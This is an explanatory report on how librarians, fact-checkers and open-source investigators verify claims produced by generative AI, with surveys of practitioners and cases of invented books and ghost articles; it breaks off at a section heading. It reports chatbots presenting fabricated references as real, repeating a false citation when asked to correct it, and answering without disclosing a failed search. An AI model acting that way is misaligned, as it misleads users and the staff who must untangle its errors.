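# How reference librarians, fact-checkers and open-source investigators are adapting to generative AI

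## How librarians, fact-checkers and open-source investigators check claims

Reference librarians, fact-checkers and open-source investigators all check other people's claims. A reference librarian helps people find information, which often involves checking whether a book or article exists as described. A fact-checker decides whether a public statement is true and publishes the verdict with the evidence. An open-source investigator uses publicly available material, such as videos, satellite images and public records, to establish what happened at a given place and time. This work is known as open-source intelligence, or OSINT. A growing share of the claims all three check now comes from generative AI, programs that produce text, images and video on request.

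Suppose a river floods a town, and someone asks a chatbot whether the authorities had any warning. The chatbot quotes the mayor as telling the town council that "nobody ever showed us a report on the levee". It cites a 2016 article about the levee in an engineering journal, with volume, issue and page numbers, and includes a photograph captioned as the breach on the morning of the flood. Any of these could be genuine, but the reader couldn't tell which by looking at the answer.

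### How a chatbot produces a false reference

The program behind a chatbot is a large language model (LLM). During training, it learns from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. To answer a question, it produces a likely next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text so far, and repeats. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, staff of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, explain that the model therefore produces what is statistically likely, which is different from evaluating whether it is true. When the result is fluent and false, people call it a hallucination.

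References are among the easiest parts of scholarly writing to imitate because they all have the same slots (author, year, title, journal, volume, pages), and a model can fill each one with something likely without looking anything up. *Known item search*, by the information scientist Birger Hjørland, gives an example. ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave Hjørland a reference to an article by Kenneth M. Sayre, "Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind: The Neglected MacKay-McCulloch Exchange", in a 2009 issue of the journal *Kybernetes*. The journal exists, and the volume, issue and year fit together. Sayre also wrote a book with the same main title but without the subtitle. But the article is not on the pages given, and a Google search for the subtitle returned nothing. When Hjørland pointed out the error and asked for a correction, the chatbot repeated the reference with a different issue number,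 which was also wrong.

A chatbot could produce this reference one token at a time. After Sayre's name, the title of Sayre's real book is a likely continuation. Hjørland wanted information about MacKay, so a subtitle about MacKay is also likely, and a cybernetics journal is likely to follow a title like that. Each step is reasonable, but the resulting reference is to a work that doesn't exist. A citation to a nonexistent work is called a fabricated reference, and one assembled partly from elements of real publications, like this one, is called a chimeric reference. The same process usually gives the right answer for a famous work, because the correct reference appears so often in the training text that it is also the likely one. So a reader who checks the best-known item in a chatbot's list and finds it correct has learned very little about the obscure ones.

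Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. A separate program fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. This makes it much more likely that a cited source exists, since the model can copy the reference from a real page, and the reader gets a link to open. But the model still generates the answer token by token, and nothing guarantees that the linked page supports the sentence beside it. Search can also bring in false references that people have copied from one another online. When a search fails, the chatbot may answer without reporting the failure. In late 2025, WITNESS staff asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to trace a viral AI-generated clip of OpenAI's chief executive shoplifting. Gemini found no match but still returned irrelevant information.

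### Reference librarians

A librarian starts by talking with the person asking, in what the profession calls the reference interview. A draft revision of the *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), published by RUSA, the American Library Association's reference division, describes the steps. The librarian lets people describe what they need fully and in their own words, then asks open questions, then narrower ones such as "Where have you already looked?". After that, the librarian rephrases the request and asks whether that is right. While searching, the librarian also checks the request itself for misspellings and factual errors. The librarian explains the search so that the user could repeat it, and asks before finishing whether the answer is enough.

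The draft's sample questions leave out where the reference came from, which is the most important question for the levee article. Under the American Library Association's *National Interlibrary Loan Code, 1968* (1968), a library that wanted to borrow an item it could not verify had to write "Cannot verify" on the request and give complete information on the original source of the reference. If it left this out and the details looked wrong, the lending library could return the request without making any special effort to identify the item. If the source is a chatbot, recording that gives the librarian reason to doubt that the article exists, as well as its page numbers.

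The librarian then runs a known-item search, a search for one specific work that the user believes exists. The user can be mistaken, because some works exist only in references to them. Librarians have long called such a work a bibliographical ghost, and Hjørland notes that one of the most famous is a heavily cited paper that the information scientist Gerard Salton never wrote. Hjørland lists four possible reasons for an empty search: the user's details are wrong, the library's own records are wrong, the library does not have the work, or the work is a ghost. The librarian first tries the user's details in larger databases. If that fails, the librarian searches for each part of the reference separately, so that one wrong detail cannot spoil every search.

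Librarians' guides recommend specific tools for checking whether a cited work exists. For books, Duke Law's *This Citation Does Not Exist* (2023) recommends Google Books and WorldCat, a combined catalogue of libraries around the world. *Asking AI To Find Research Literature*, a guide from the nursing college BSMCON, sends students to the journal's website to look for the article in the contents list of the cited volume and issue. The library of the University of Arizona Global Campus (UAGC) adds some warning signs. One is a title that echoes the wording of the student's assignment, which is a good reason for suspicion because the assignment was probably part of the prompt. Another is a common author name such as "Smith, J.", which is a much weaker reason because many real authors are called Smith.

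A faulty citation may still refer to a real source. Times Higher Education's *Broken citation or academic misconduct* distinguishes between a real source cited with a wrong detail, a citation to the wrong version (such as a preprint cited as the final article), a real source in an untrustworthy venue, and a source that does not seem to exist. Each problem needs a different fix, and a librarian who calls every mismatch a fabrication will wrongly dismiss many real articles whose citations have a mistyped year.

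If the work seems to be real but the library lacks it, the librarian turns to interlibrary loan, in which one library obtains a work from another for its user. In the United States, libraries do this under a voluntary code, currently the American Library Association's *Interlibrary Loan Code for the United States With Explanatory Text* (2023). Southeastern, a regional network in New York State, reprints the text in *Adopting Changes to Regional Inter-library Loan Code* (2024). The requesting library must describe the item completely and accurately and identify libraries that own it. If it cannot identify an owner, it may still send the request to a likely one, such as the university where a dissertation was written. A library that cannot fill a request must say why. The code's examples of helpful reasons are "non-circulating" and "in use", both of which apply only to items that exist.

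Every interlibrary loan request is also a second check on whether the work exists, made by staff at another library who have their own catalogue and no stake in the answer. This check is expensive, and it depends on a skill that libraries have let decline. Hjørland writes that staff in large libraries were once trained in verification and followed an almost algorithmic procedure for searching national bibliographies, but that libraries no longer tend to do this so formally.

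The levee article is quick to check. The librarian searches for the title, then for the author together with the subject, then opens the contents list of the cited issue. If a different article occupies those pages and nothing turns up elsewhere, the librarian can conclude that the cited article does not exist. Under Hjørland's rule, a reasonably detailed reference that nobody can verify counts as a ghost, while one with too little detail counts as lost for now. The rule works well for journals because the librarian can read an issue's full contents list. It works less well for a consultant's report to a town council, because no complete list of such reports exists and the librarian may only be able to say that the report was not found.

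Finding a copy of the article would prove only that it exists. Somebody would still have to read it to learn whether it warned of a breach.

### Fact-checkers

Most fact-checking organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at the Poynter Institute in the United States, surveyed its members for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Of the 141 organisations that replied, from 71 countries, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. IFCN also maintains the field's common rulebook. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out five principles, on fairness, sources, funding, methodology and corrections, divided into 31 criteria. Independent assessors judge each applicant against the criteria, and IFCN's advisory board reviews their assessment.

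With so few people, fact-checkers first have to choose which claims to check. Under the Code, they select claims mainly by reach and importance and publish a statement of how they do it. Practice can be looser. For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed. None of the five organisations had general guidelines for selecting claims, though two were outside IFCN. The fact-checkers tried to pick the claims that would affect their audience and society most, which they estimated by intuition.

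Next, the fact-checker asks whoever made the claim for evidence. IFCN says this is often impossible with online claims, and that fact-checkers should not delay the check if they get no reply. It also says they can still judge the original statement if the speaker later adds caveats.

When fact-checkers then gather evidence, the Code requires them to use the best available primary source, such as the statistics office's own table rather than a newspaper's account of it. They must also have more than one named source for every key element of a claim, unless only one relevant source exists. The fact-checkers whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed used news media for background and never relied on Wikipedia. They avoided secondary sources, with the major exception of other organisations' fact-checks. When a source is unfamiliar, fact-checkers tend to leave it and see what others say about it,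 a habit known as lateral reading, which researchers have since tried in experiments on students and the public. Staying on the page and judging it by its tone and design was never very safe, and an LLM can write anything in a credible tone.

A colleague reads each fact-check before publication, and all the organisations in the Central European interviews had at least one editor do this. The published article sets out the evidence on both sides and links to the sources so that readers can repeat the work. If someone later shows credible evidence of a mistake, the organisation corrects it openly and tries to make sure that people who saw the original also see the correction.

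Unlike fact-checkers who publish verdicts on public claims, magazine fact-checkers work on their own magazine's draft before publication. They go through it line by line, checking names, dates, quotations and details such as the colour of a house. The writer hands over notes and recordings, and the checker telephones the people in the story. Errors are removed before readers see them. Checkers don't choose claims by reach, because the whole draft has to be right. Checking this thoroughly is practical for little more than a few articles a week from writers who cooperate.

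A fact-checker's first step, judging a claim's reach, is hard with the mayor's quotation because a chatbot gives its answer privately to one person. Many other people may have seen the same false quotation, or nobody else may have. Asking the chatbot for evidence is also of limited use. It can supply links if it searched, but a request to confirm the quotation mostly produces more generated text, as Hjørland's second attempt did. It is more useful to ask the mayor and the clerk who keeps the council's minutes and recordings.

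A fact-checker can confirm the quotation with a recording of the mayor saying those words, provided it includes enough context to show what the mayor meant. A complete recording of the named meeting can refute it if the mayor says nothing of the kind. The Central European fact-checkers described watching hours of video, often without any result. If the chatbot named no meeting, the fact-checker has no finite record to search and can report only that no evidence supports the quotation, a weaker finding than that the mayor never said it.

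### Open-source investigators

Investigators first save a photograph or video, because the post may disappear or be edited. They keep the file, the web address, the account name and the time of capture, and save a copy to a public web archive where possible. Careful investigators also compute a hash, a short code derived from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, so they can later show they analysed the same file they collected.

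The second job is to find the earliest copy of the picture or video. Reverse image search takes a picture as the query and returns similar ones. Hrckova and colleagues found that fact-checkers valued InVID, which splits a video into still frames for searching. An early copy may carry the original caption and lead to the person who took the picture. It can also disprove the claim immediately, since a photograph that was online in 2011 cannot show this year's flood.

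If the picture passes that check, the investigator works out where it was taken by matching buildings, skyline, terrain and roads against satellite images and other public pictures of the place. This is called geolocation. Chronolocation establishes when the picture was taken. The direction and length of shadows narrow down the hour, while weather reports, advertisements and the state of buildings narrow down the date. WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, made a test case using a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that fire destroyed in July 2025. They edited an image of it to show the building intact and stamped it 15 October 2025. An investigator who looks up the building's recent history can reject that date without analysing the image's pixels.

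The last check is corroboration from other footage, witnesses or records. These sources must be independent, so ten accounts that repost one clip count as one source. The investigator then publishes the steps so that anyone with the same public material can reach the same result. According to the WITNESS paper, the field's credibility depends on this repeatability.

These steps are good at showing that an event happened in a place, but less good at showing that a particular piece of footage is genuine. When convincing fakes were hard to make, investigators could often safely treat the two as one question. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish. Nobody disputed that the strike happened. Some fact-checkers and forensics experts matched the video to the buildings and to other footage and declared it real, while specialists in AI detection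 pointed to odd blurring and an implausible blast. WITNESS calls the case unsolved.

If the chatbot found the levee photograph through search, the investigator can go back to the source page and perhaps contact the photographer. If a program generated it, no earlier copy will turn up, but none will turn up for a genuine picture that nobody has posted before either, so the absence proves little. The investigator would look for the pumping station and the church tower on a satellite image, compare the water's height with the river gauge, and collect other people's pictures of the breach. A copy from before the breach, or a tower on the wrong bank, would show that the caption is wrong. Confirming the caption takes much more evidence: a matching place and time, independent pictures that agree in detail, and preferably the original file from the person who took it. With less than that, the investigator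 can report that the levee broke there that morning but leave the photograph unconfirmed.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers face a similar problem. Developers train and supervise AI systems partly by having people judge the output, which works only as long as people can tell good output from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI output that is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided, for example by having one AI system criticise another's work for a human judge. Much of the research takes the human judge as given and concentrates on the systems that support them. Librarians, fact-checkers and investigators are experienced human judges in roughly this position. They face more claims than they can examine, mostly outside their expertise, and have had to learn which claims to take up, what outside evidence to demand and when to stop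 looking. They developed their routines around human sources, who can usually be contacted and who rarely fabricate an entire article, including page numbers, without a motive. We need to examine cases to learn how much of their method still works when the source is an LLM.

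## What surveys of librarians, fact-checkers and the public report

Surveys provide the broadest evidence on how these jobs are changing. Surveys of fact-checkers are the easiest to interpret because the field is small and has a membership list. Between 3 and 15 February 2026, IFCN surveyed every signatory of its Code of Principles about 2025, and 141 organisations (77.5%) replied. Librarians are far more numerous, and many surveys of them rely on whoever saw an invitation and chose to answer. Nobody seems to have surveyed open-source investigators on a comparable scale.

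### Fact-checkers

Of the 137 fact-checking organisations that answered IFCN's survey, 73 (53.3%) said they had integrated AI tools into their workflows, and another 38 (27.7%) had tested tools without adopting them. Yet 106 (77.4%) said they use AI for research or information gathering, so at least 33 do research with AI without calling it integrated. Most of those 33 are probably among the 38 testers. The figures differ because they come from separate questions. One was about whether the organisation had adopted AI. The other was a list of uses from which respondents selected all that applied, and an organisation could select "research" if one employee sometimes asks a chatbot for background.

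Seven organisations (5.1%) use no AI, down from 20% in 2024. This drop is stronger evidence of change than the 53.3% figure, because respondents could interpret "integrated" in more ways than "we do not use AI tools".

IFCN also asked whether organisations tell readers when AI has played a significant part in producing a fact-check. Of the 130 that answered, 40% said they do, 4.6% said they do not, and 51.5% said the question did not apply to them. The likeliest explanation for that last group is that AI plays no significant part in their published fact-checks, even though nearly all of them use it for something. Translation was the most common use after research, at 55.5%, while only 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Most organisations (73%) expect AI to have a supporting role over the next three years, and the share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. The obstacle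 they named most often was ethical and editorial concerns.

Just over half of the organisations (50.4%) now have formal guidelines for using AI, up from 32% a year earlier, and another 27% are writing them. Asked about deepfakes and other synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered), 49.6% called them a major challenge to their work and 42.3% a moderate one. These ratings don't show how often the organisations encounter such media, and IFCN gives no count of fact-checks that dealt with AI-generated material.

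Fact-checking organisations are losing staff. In 2025, 38.3% cut full-time employees and 23.4% added some, compared with 14.9% and 42.6% in 2024. The survey results suggest that the cuts are due to a lack of money rather than to software replacing fact-checkers. Revenue fell at 45.3% of organisations, 89.1% named funding among their biggest challenges, and three-quarters now describe their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Meta, which pays outside organisations to check posts on its platforms, announced in January 2025 that it would end that programme in the United States. Meta's average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3% in a year, and TikTok's fell from 11.9% to 5.1%.

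The share of fact-checking organisations covering each listed topic also fell. For climate science, it fell from 75.2% to 55.5%. IFCN says it is unclear whether the organisations ran short of people or narrowed their scope on purpose. Either way, how much checking gets done depends heavily on a few funders, whose decisions have little to do with how many false claims are circulating.

A survey of current members leaves out organisations that have closed. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University counts active fact-checking projects directly, and its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 10 projects started in 2025 while more than 30 stopped posting. One of those that stopped, the Ireland-based Logically Facts, had lost its revenue from Meta and TikTok. The total stood at 437 on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but more than double the number ten years ago. The closures may help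 explain why the share of organisations in the IFCN survey with ten or fewer full-time employees fell from 73.7% to 61.7% in a year when more organisations shrank than grew. If small organisations closed or didn't answer the survey, the remaining ones would be larger on average even if none had hired anyone.

### Librarians

The Library Freedom Project, which trains library workers in the ethics of technology, collected 555 survey responses over three weeks in September and October 2025. *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026) gives preliminary results. Respondents were worried about misinformation and fakes (90.8%) and about inaccuracy and hallucinations (85.9%). Most (57.9%) said their library had no AI policy, 24.4% said it was working on one, and 17.9% said it had one.

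These respondents chose to take part, and the organiser campaigns on the subject. Wilson uses the slides to urge library workers to "take a public critical stance when possible" and to offer talking points against hype. People who already agree with that stance are more likely to hear about such a survey and to complete it. The question also listed sixteen possible concerns, and ticking "inaccuracy" on a list takes little effort.

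*Artificial Intelligence in Finnish Public Libraries* (2026), a Helsinki City Library survey of 575 public library staff, found that 88.0% were concerned about reliability. Its organiser did not set out to argue for or against AI, so the high figure in the American survey is probably not just a result of who answered it. However, the Finnish staff also chose their concerns from a list, so their answers don't show how strong those concerns were.

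Surveys give very different figures for how many librarians use AI, possibly because they count use differently. Luo (2025), in *How Librarians Are Using Generative AI*, found that 66.5% of 272 librarians use it at work, and on average they rated its effectiveness at 6.76 out of 10. Among Finnish library staff, 10.6% use it regularly, 27.1% use it occasionally and another 30.5% have tried it. In total, 68.2% have used it at least once, so the two groups may behave quite similarly.

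Even an answer of "never" can be unreliable. In the Finnish survey, 183 people said they had not used AI in their work, but only 114 ticked "no current use" when they saw a list of possible uses. Translation was the most popular item on the list, and some respondents probably don't think of a translation program as AI until they see it listed.

In March 2026, 698 directors of American public and academic libraries answered a survey for OCLC Research's *What 698 library leaders are telling us about AI*. OCLC is the library cooperative that runs WorldCat. Of these directors, 24% use AI daily, 40% occasionally, and 36% infrequently or not at all. Daily use is far more common among directors of big research libraries (67%) than among those of small public libraries (14%). Only 13% of all the directors felt more excited than concerned about AI in their library.

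OCLC Research invited 5,670 directors, and about 12% replied. It states a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. The margin doesn't account for the possibility that directors who never think about AI may have been less likely to reply.

Clarivate, a company that sells software and databases to libraries, runs its own international survey. NISO's *2025 Pulse of the Library Report Shares Data on AI Implementation, Attitudes* (2025) reports that 67% of libraries in the 2025 edition were exploring or implementing AI, but 35% of those were still at the earliest stage of evaluation. The 67% may therefore include libraries that have only discussed AI. Clarivate's *Pulse of the Library 2026* (2026) describes few gains in implementation and no improvement in confidence. That result is more believable because it runs against a vendor's interest in making adoption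 look inevitable.

Older surveys of academic library staff mostly asked how well people understood AI. Before 2025, 760 people started Lo's questionnaire for *Evaluating AI Literacy in Academic Libraries*, and 605 finished it. Of those who rated their own understanding of AI, 45.4% called it moderate and 3.7% very high. Lo warns that the volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI, the opposite of the bias one would expect among the Library Freedom Project's respondents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Library* (Lewis, Cline and colleagues, 2026) is based on replies from 71 science and engineering librarians, collected in May and June 2024. At that time, 52.1% had already used or discussed AI in research consultations with library users.

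A later survey, Ithaka S+R's *US Library Survey 2025*, drew replies from 483 deans and directors of academic libraries in November and December 2025, a response rate of 36%. The scientific publisher Elsevier sponsored it, according to the company's own summary, *Four key findings in the 2025 Ithaka S+R Librarian Survey* (2026). Of the respondents, 72% considered it highly important that their library help students develop AI literacy. As the main constraints on making changes in their library, 81% chose money and 57% chose a lack of staff capacity.

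Several of these surveys included a question about rules for using AI, and the answers vary widely.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Answer about AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFCN | Fact-checking organisations | February 2026 | 50.4% have formal guidelines |
| Helsinki City Library | Finnish public library staff | Published June 2026 | 27.2% say their municipality has clear guidance |
| Wilson | Library workers | September–October 2025 | 17.9% say their library has an AI policy |
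| Lewis and colleagues | US science and engineering librarians | May–June 2024 | 8.7% say their institution has issued guidance |
| OCLC Research | US library directors | March 2026 | 7% say they give clear direction and expectations |

These figures shouldn't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. A director who has issued a policy may still say that it gives no clear direction. Staff may not know what policies exist. In Finland, the most common answer was "cannot say", at 38.2%. Still, the gap between fact-checkers and librarians is so wide that differences in wording probably don't explain all of it. Fact-checkers who sign the IFCN code already have to publish their methods, so adding a page about AI is a smaller step for them than for a town library whose rules come from the municipality.

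### The public

A chatbot's claim usually reaches a librarian or fact-checker only after someone else has had the chance to check it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,503 Americans whether they check chatbots' output. The survey ran from 8 to 14 May 2025, and its sample matched the US census on age, gender, race, region and income. The researchers work at Google, which makes a chatbot, and at the research institute of the Ad Council, which produces public service advertising.

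Seventy per cent of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. The researchers then asked an open question about whether people check the results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least some of the time, and only 13% said they always check. These are shares of those who answered, not of all 1,503 respondents, more than a third of whom did not use generative AI at all.

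A quarter of the answers mentioned comparing the result with other sources. People ran a web search, opened the links the chatbot gave or asked someone who knew the subject, much as fact-checkers do when they read laterally. A few compared several chatbots, which is a weaker test because two models can make the same error. The true share could be higher than 25%, since people answered in their own words and some may not have thought to mention comparing sources. The 75% who said they check at all may well be too high a figure, because people know they are supposed to check and the survey relied on their own reports.

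Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach misses every error the user can't spot. The invented article that ChatGPT attributed to Kenneth Sayre, for example, would not have looked suspicious to anyone who didn't search for it.

In 24% of the answers, people said they seldom or never check, often for sensible reasons. Some used AI only for fun or for unimportant tasks. Others felt that checking defeated the purpose, and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." The more worrying group had checked at first and then stopped because the answers kept turning out right. Chatbots are less reliable on obscure subjects, so someone who starts with easy questions may learn to trust them before asking harder ones. Chatbots have improved a great deal since May 2025. Kelley and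 colleagues note that how inclined people are to check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler.

### Hours and caseloads

These surveys recorded what people think and which tools they have adopted. They did not measure how many hours staff spend checking AI output or how many AI-related requests they handle. If 88% of librarians worry about reliability, each might still encounter an invented book as rarely as once a year or as often as once a day.

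An undated market research report, *Survey of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Inter-Library Loan Management*, includes figures for how long interlibrary loan librarians spend using AI tools. The highest average for ChatGPT, about 23 minutes a week, came from colleges that charge less than $7,500 a year in tuition. These figures don't include the time librarians spend searching for articles that a chatbot made up for somebody else, although this survey comes closest to recording it. The report also gives figures for Bard, a name Google dropped for its chatbot in early 2024, so the data are probably old.

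Other surveys have found strain but have not identified its causes. For *Survey Results*, Hargadon (2026) collected answers from 1,521 library workers between February and May 2026, through an email list whose readers work mostly in public libraries. Hargadon's main conclusion is that staff are holding stretched institutions together. The Ithaka directors reported tight budgets and staff shortages, so measuring how much of the strain comes from AI would require separate figures.

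Comments from the Finnish staff are more specific. Staff described customers asking for books that an AI tool had invented, and students handing in references that nobody could verify. Many said these were no longer isolated incidents. Some also found that checking a chatbot's answer took longer than an ordinary search. These are believable accounts from people who do the work, but they don't include numbers. Helsinki City Library also used Claude and ChatGPT to help identify recurring themes in the comments, so the word "many" is based partly on analysis by language models.

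Estimating the burden on a library requires knowing how many requests it receives, what share of them come from AI, and how long each takes to resolve. Individual libraries have provided some of these figures. The Library of Virginia, for example, estimated that ChatGPT generates 15% of its emailed reference questions, as reported in Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. To find out how common such requests are, Laird, Marrese and Williams (2025), in *Call for Participation*, invited academic library workers to report their experience of "ghost" articles, with one questionnaire for interlibrary loan staff and another for reference librarians. Both closed on 17 September 2025, but as of early December 2026 the researchers do not appear to have published any results. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*,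 studied how library workers deal with hallucinated citations, using 19 comments collected from Reddit in April 2026.

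## Requests for works that do not exist

In one well-documented case, invented books reached libraries through newspapers. In May 2025 the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Chicago Sun-Times printed the same summer supplement three days apart (Hershberger, *Newspapers Run Fake Summer Reading List*, 2025). Ten of the fifteen books it recommended did not exist, including "Tidewater Dreams", attributed to Isabel Allende, and "The Rainmakers", attributed to Percival Everett. According to Connecticut Public's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), the Sun-Times had licensed the supplement from King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst, and its newsroom had neither written nor approved it. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted that he had used AI and had not double-checked the output. King Features fired him (Fortune, 2025).

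Readers then asked their libraries for the books on the list. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told the technology news site 404 Media that people had been asking for invented books since late 2022. The problem grew that summer, when people began asking for the same false titles. These readers may not have used a chatbot themselves, and they had fair reason to believe the books existed, since a newspaper had recommended them. One library made a reading list, *What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?*, that offered a real book in place of each invented one (Canton Public Library). It suggested Allende's 2025 novel in place of "Tidewater Dreams".

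A scientific journal can spread false references in the same way. In March 2026 Retraction Watch, a site that covers errors and misconduct in research publishing, reported that a psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two references from a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal. Jessica Waite, a librarian at the hospital, opened the journal issues where the two articles should have been and found different articles. Waite then searched for the rest of the reference list and found that 12 of the 14 works did not exist. The paper's author said that AI tools had added hallucinated references to a draft, which had gone to the journal by mistake. The author sent Retraction Watch a replacement list of 21 references, of which the site could verify four, and then a third list of 25 that all appeared to be real.

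Waite told the site that fake references were to be expected on the wider internet, "but not in reputable scientific journals". They are no longer very rare there. Price's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers in 2026 Shows Fabricated References* (2026) summarises an analysis that found them in about one in 277 biomedical papers indexed in PubMed in 2026.

Journalists most often quote the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT generates 15% of its emailed reference questions. Sarah Falls, the state library's chief of researcher engagement, gave this figure to Scientific American in December 2025 and added that some of these questions include hallucinated citations. The share with false citations must therefore be smaller. Falls did not give that share or the number of emails, and she did not explain how staff recognise ChatGPT's writing. Popular Science's *Librarians can't keep up with bad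 AI* applies the 15% to all the reference questions her staff receive, which would include those asked by phone or in person.

In a blog post from about May 2026, the Library of Virginia reported that these emails were increasing and that they often cite nonexistent material, including historical documents that a chatbot has attributed to the library's own collection. The library acknowledged that outright falsehoods may be less common than in the early days of chatbots. The emails could still be increasing if many more people now use chatbots for research.

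The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a heavily used archive on its humanitarian work, has had similar trouble. It warns in *Important notice* (ICRC) that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. They have invented a *Journal of International Relief* and an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". Chatbots do sometimes decline to answer, although the ICRC says they always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. In a January 2026 test described in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (Ojala, 2026), a journalist asked three chatbots to define a made-up idiom about ketchup in a pocket and mustard up a sleeve. ChatGPT and Gemini explained it, but Claude declined.

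Ojala had expected requests for nonexistent articles to fall as library users learned about the problem, but writes that they "keep coming". Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at Michigan State University, finds the false references harder to spot than they used to be. She told the local radio station WKAR (*Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*) that some people now arrive with an answer in mind and want the library to verify it.

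Reporters are more likely to cover a request for an imaginary journal than a week spent finding real articles, so these reports can't show how common the requests are. They are good evidence that public, university, hospital and state libraries receive such requests, and that a single one can take a lot of staff time. There are also fewer independent reports than a web search suggests. Futurism, Popular Science and Gizmodo (in *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*) all retold the Scientific American article, so the four articles rest largely on one interview with Falls and one notice from the ICRC.

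Academic research on the subject rests on only slightly broader evidence. In August 2026 Jinio and Lastimosa presented a study at the congress of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA). They started discussion threads on Reddit and sorted the 19 comments they collected into four themes: reference work as verification and repair, changes in workflow, trust and authority, and selective use of AI. They conclude that AI is shifting librarians' work towards checking and correcting plausible errors. The comments came from people in academic, public, science and archival libraries, which suggests that the experience is not limited to one kind of library. But 19 comments are too few to estimate precisely how common it is. Even in a random sample of that size, a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and this sample was not random,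 because a thread about AI attracts people who have something to say about it.

### Testing a suspect reference

AskAway, a Canadian service that answers library questions by chat, gives a typical example in its undated guide *How to Handle AI Generated References* (AskAway). Someone asked for the full text of "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework" by Nikitah Okembe-RA Imani, in the *Journal of African American Studies*, volume 13, number 2 (June 2009), pages 133–147. The article does not exist, although Imani is a real scholar and the journal, volume and issue number are all real.

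The quickest test is to search for the exact title. AskAway tells its staff to try a search engine before they spend time in a library system, and Ojala reports that medical librarians have discussed using Google Scholar in the same way. Many invented titles return nothing. Some still return results because somebody has already copied the reference into a published paper or onto the web, which the librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes as already contaminated. An invented book may also share its title with a real one. Staff at Canton Public Library found that "Hurricane Season", "Migrations" and "Salt & Honey" are all real books, but by different authors from those on the newspapers' list, so a search by title alone would have seemed to confirm at least three of the ten invented books.

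For an article, the librarian next reads the contents list of the cited journal issue, as Waite did, to see what is on those pages. Confirming that the volume and issue exist isn't enough, because those in the Imani reference do. Checking the contents list exposes nearly every invented article. But it can't be done for a reference that names no journal, such as one to a letter in an archive, and it can make a real article cited with a mistyped year look invented.

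An author's list of publications helps distinguish a mistyped reference from an invented one. If Imani had published that article in a different journal, it would probably be on the list. This check fails when the named author has no public list, or has a name so common that nobody can tell which list to consult. Lists that websites compile automatically can also contain errors. ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, repeatedly asks Ojala to confirm an article that is hers but has the wrong title. Living authors can confirm or deny a title more directly. The novelist Min Jin Lee announced on social media that she had not written and would not be writing "Nightshade Market", another title from the newspapers' list, as PEN America reported in *AI-Generated Fake Book Reflects Danger to Journalism*.

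Many articles also have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page online. If the code leads nowhere or to a different article, something in the reference is wrong. But a chatbot can attach a real article's DOI to an invented title, and testing only whether the code works will not catch this. A missing DOI means little, because references often do not include one, Springer Nature's research integrity director, Chris Graf, told Retraction Watch. He also said that simple tools for identifying hallucinated references can produce false positives.

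The best test for a book is to search a combined, or union, catalogue such as WorldCat. Kristan searches his own library's catalogue and then WorldCat, and becomes suspicious if something that looks like an ordinary book is in neither. He makes an exception for zines, broadcasts and other things that libraries may never have catalogued. He sometimes traces a title to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, which is one way AI-generated books enter the market. Such a book does exist, so it passes any test of existence, even if its contents are poor.

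Finally, the librarian asks where the reference came from. In *The Case of the Phantom Article* (Library of Virginia, 2023), librarian Rebecca Schneider describes a search in which this should have come first. A researcher wanted a journal article from the 1970s by a noted legal historian. Schneider's colleague Dave Grabarek could not find it in the journal, in print or online. Schneider repeated the search, then tried WorldCat and the journal database JSTOR. She also read the endnotes of the historian's other books while Grabarek went through printed indexes. Schneider did not carefully read the 300-word web post that had cited the article until after these searches. The language was repetitive and the last paragraph seemed unconnected to the rest, much like samples of ChatGPT's writing that she had seen. The post listed three sources, two of them fictional.

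Newer models write less clumsily, so style is a weaker clue than it was in 2023. Asking where a reference came from also fails when the false reference has appeared in a trusted publication. The psychologist in Waite's hospital would truthfully have answered "a Springer journal", and many of Kristan's library users could have answered "the newspaper".

Even a reference that passes all these tests may not support the claim it is attached to. Tay, writing for Singapore Management University's library in 2026, reports that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent references but still cite real ones that don't support the claim.

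### Why absence is hard to prove

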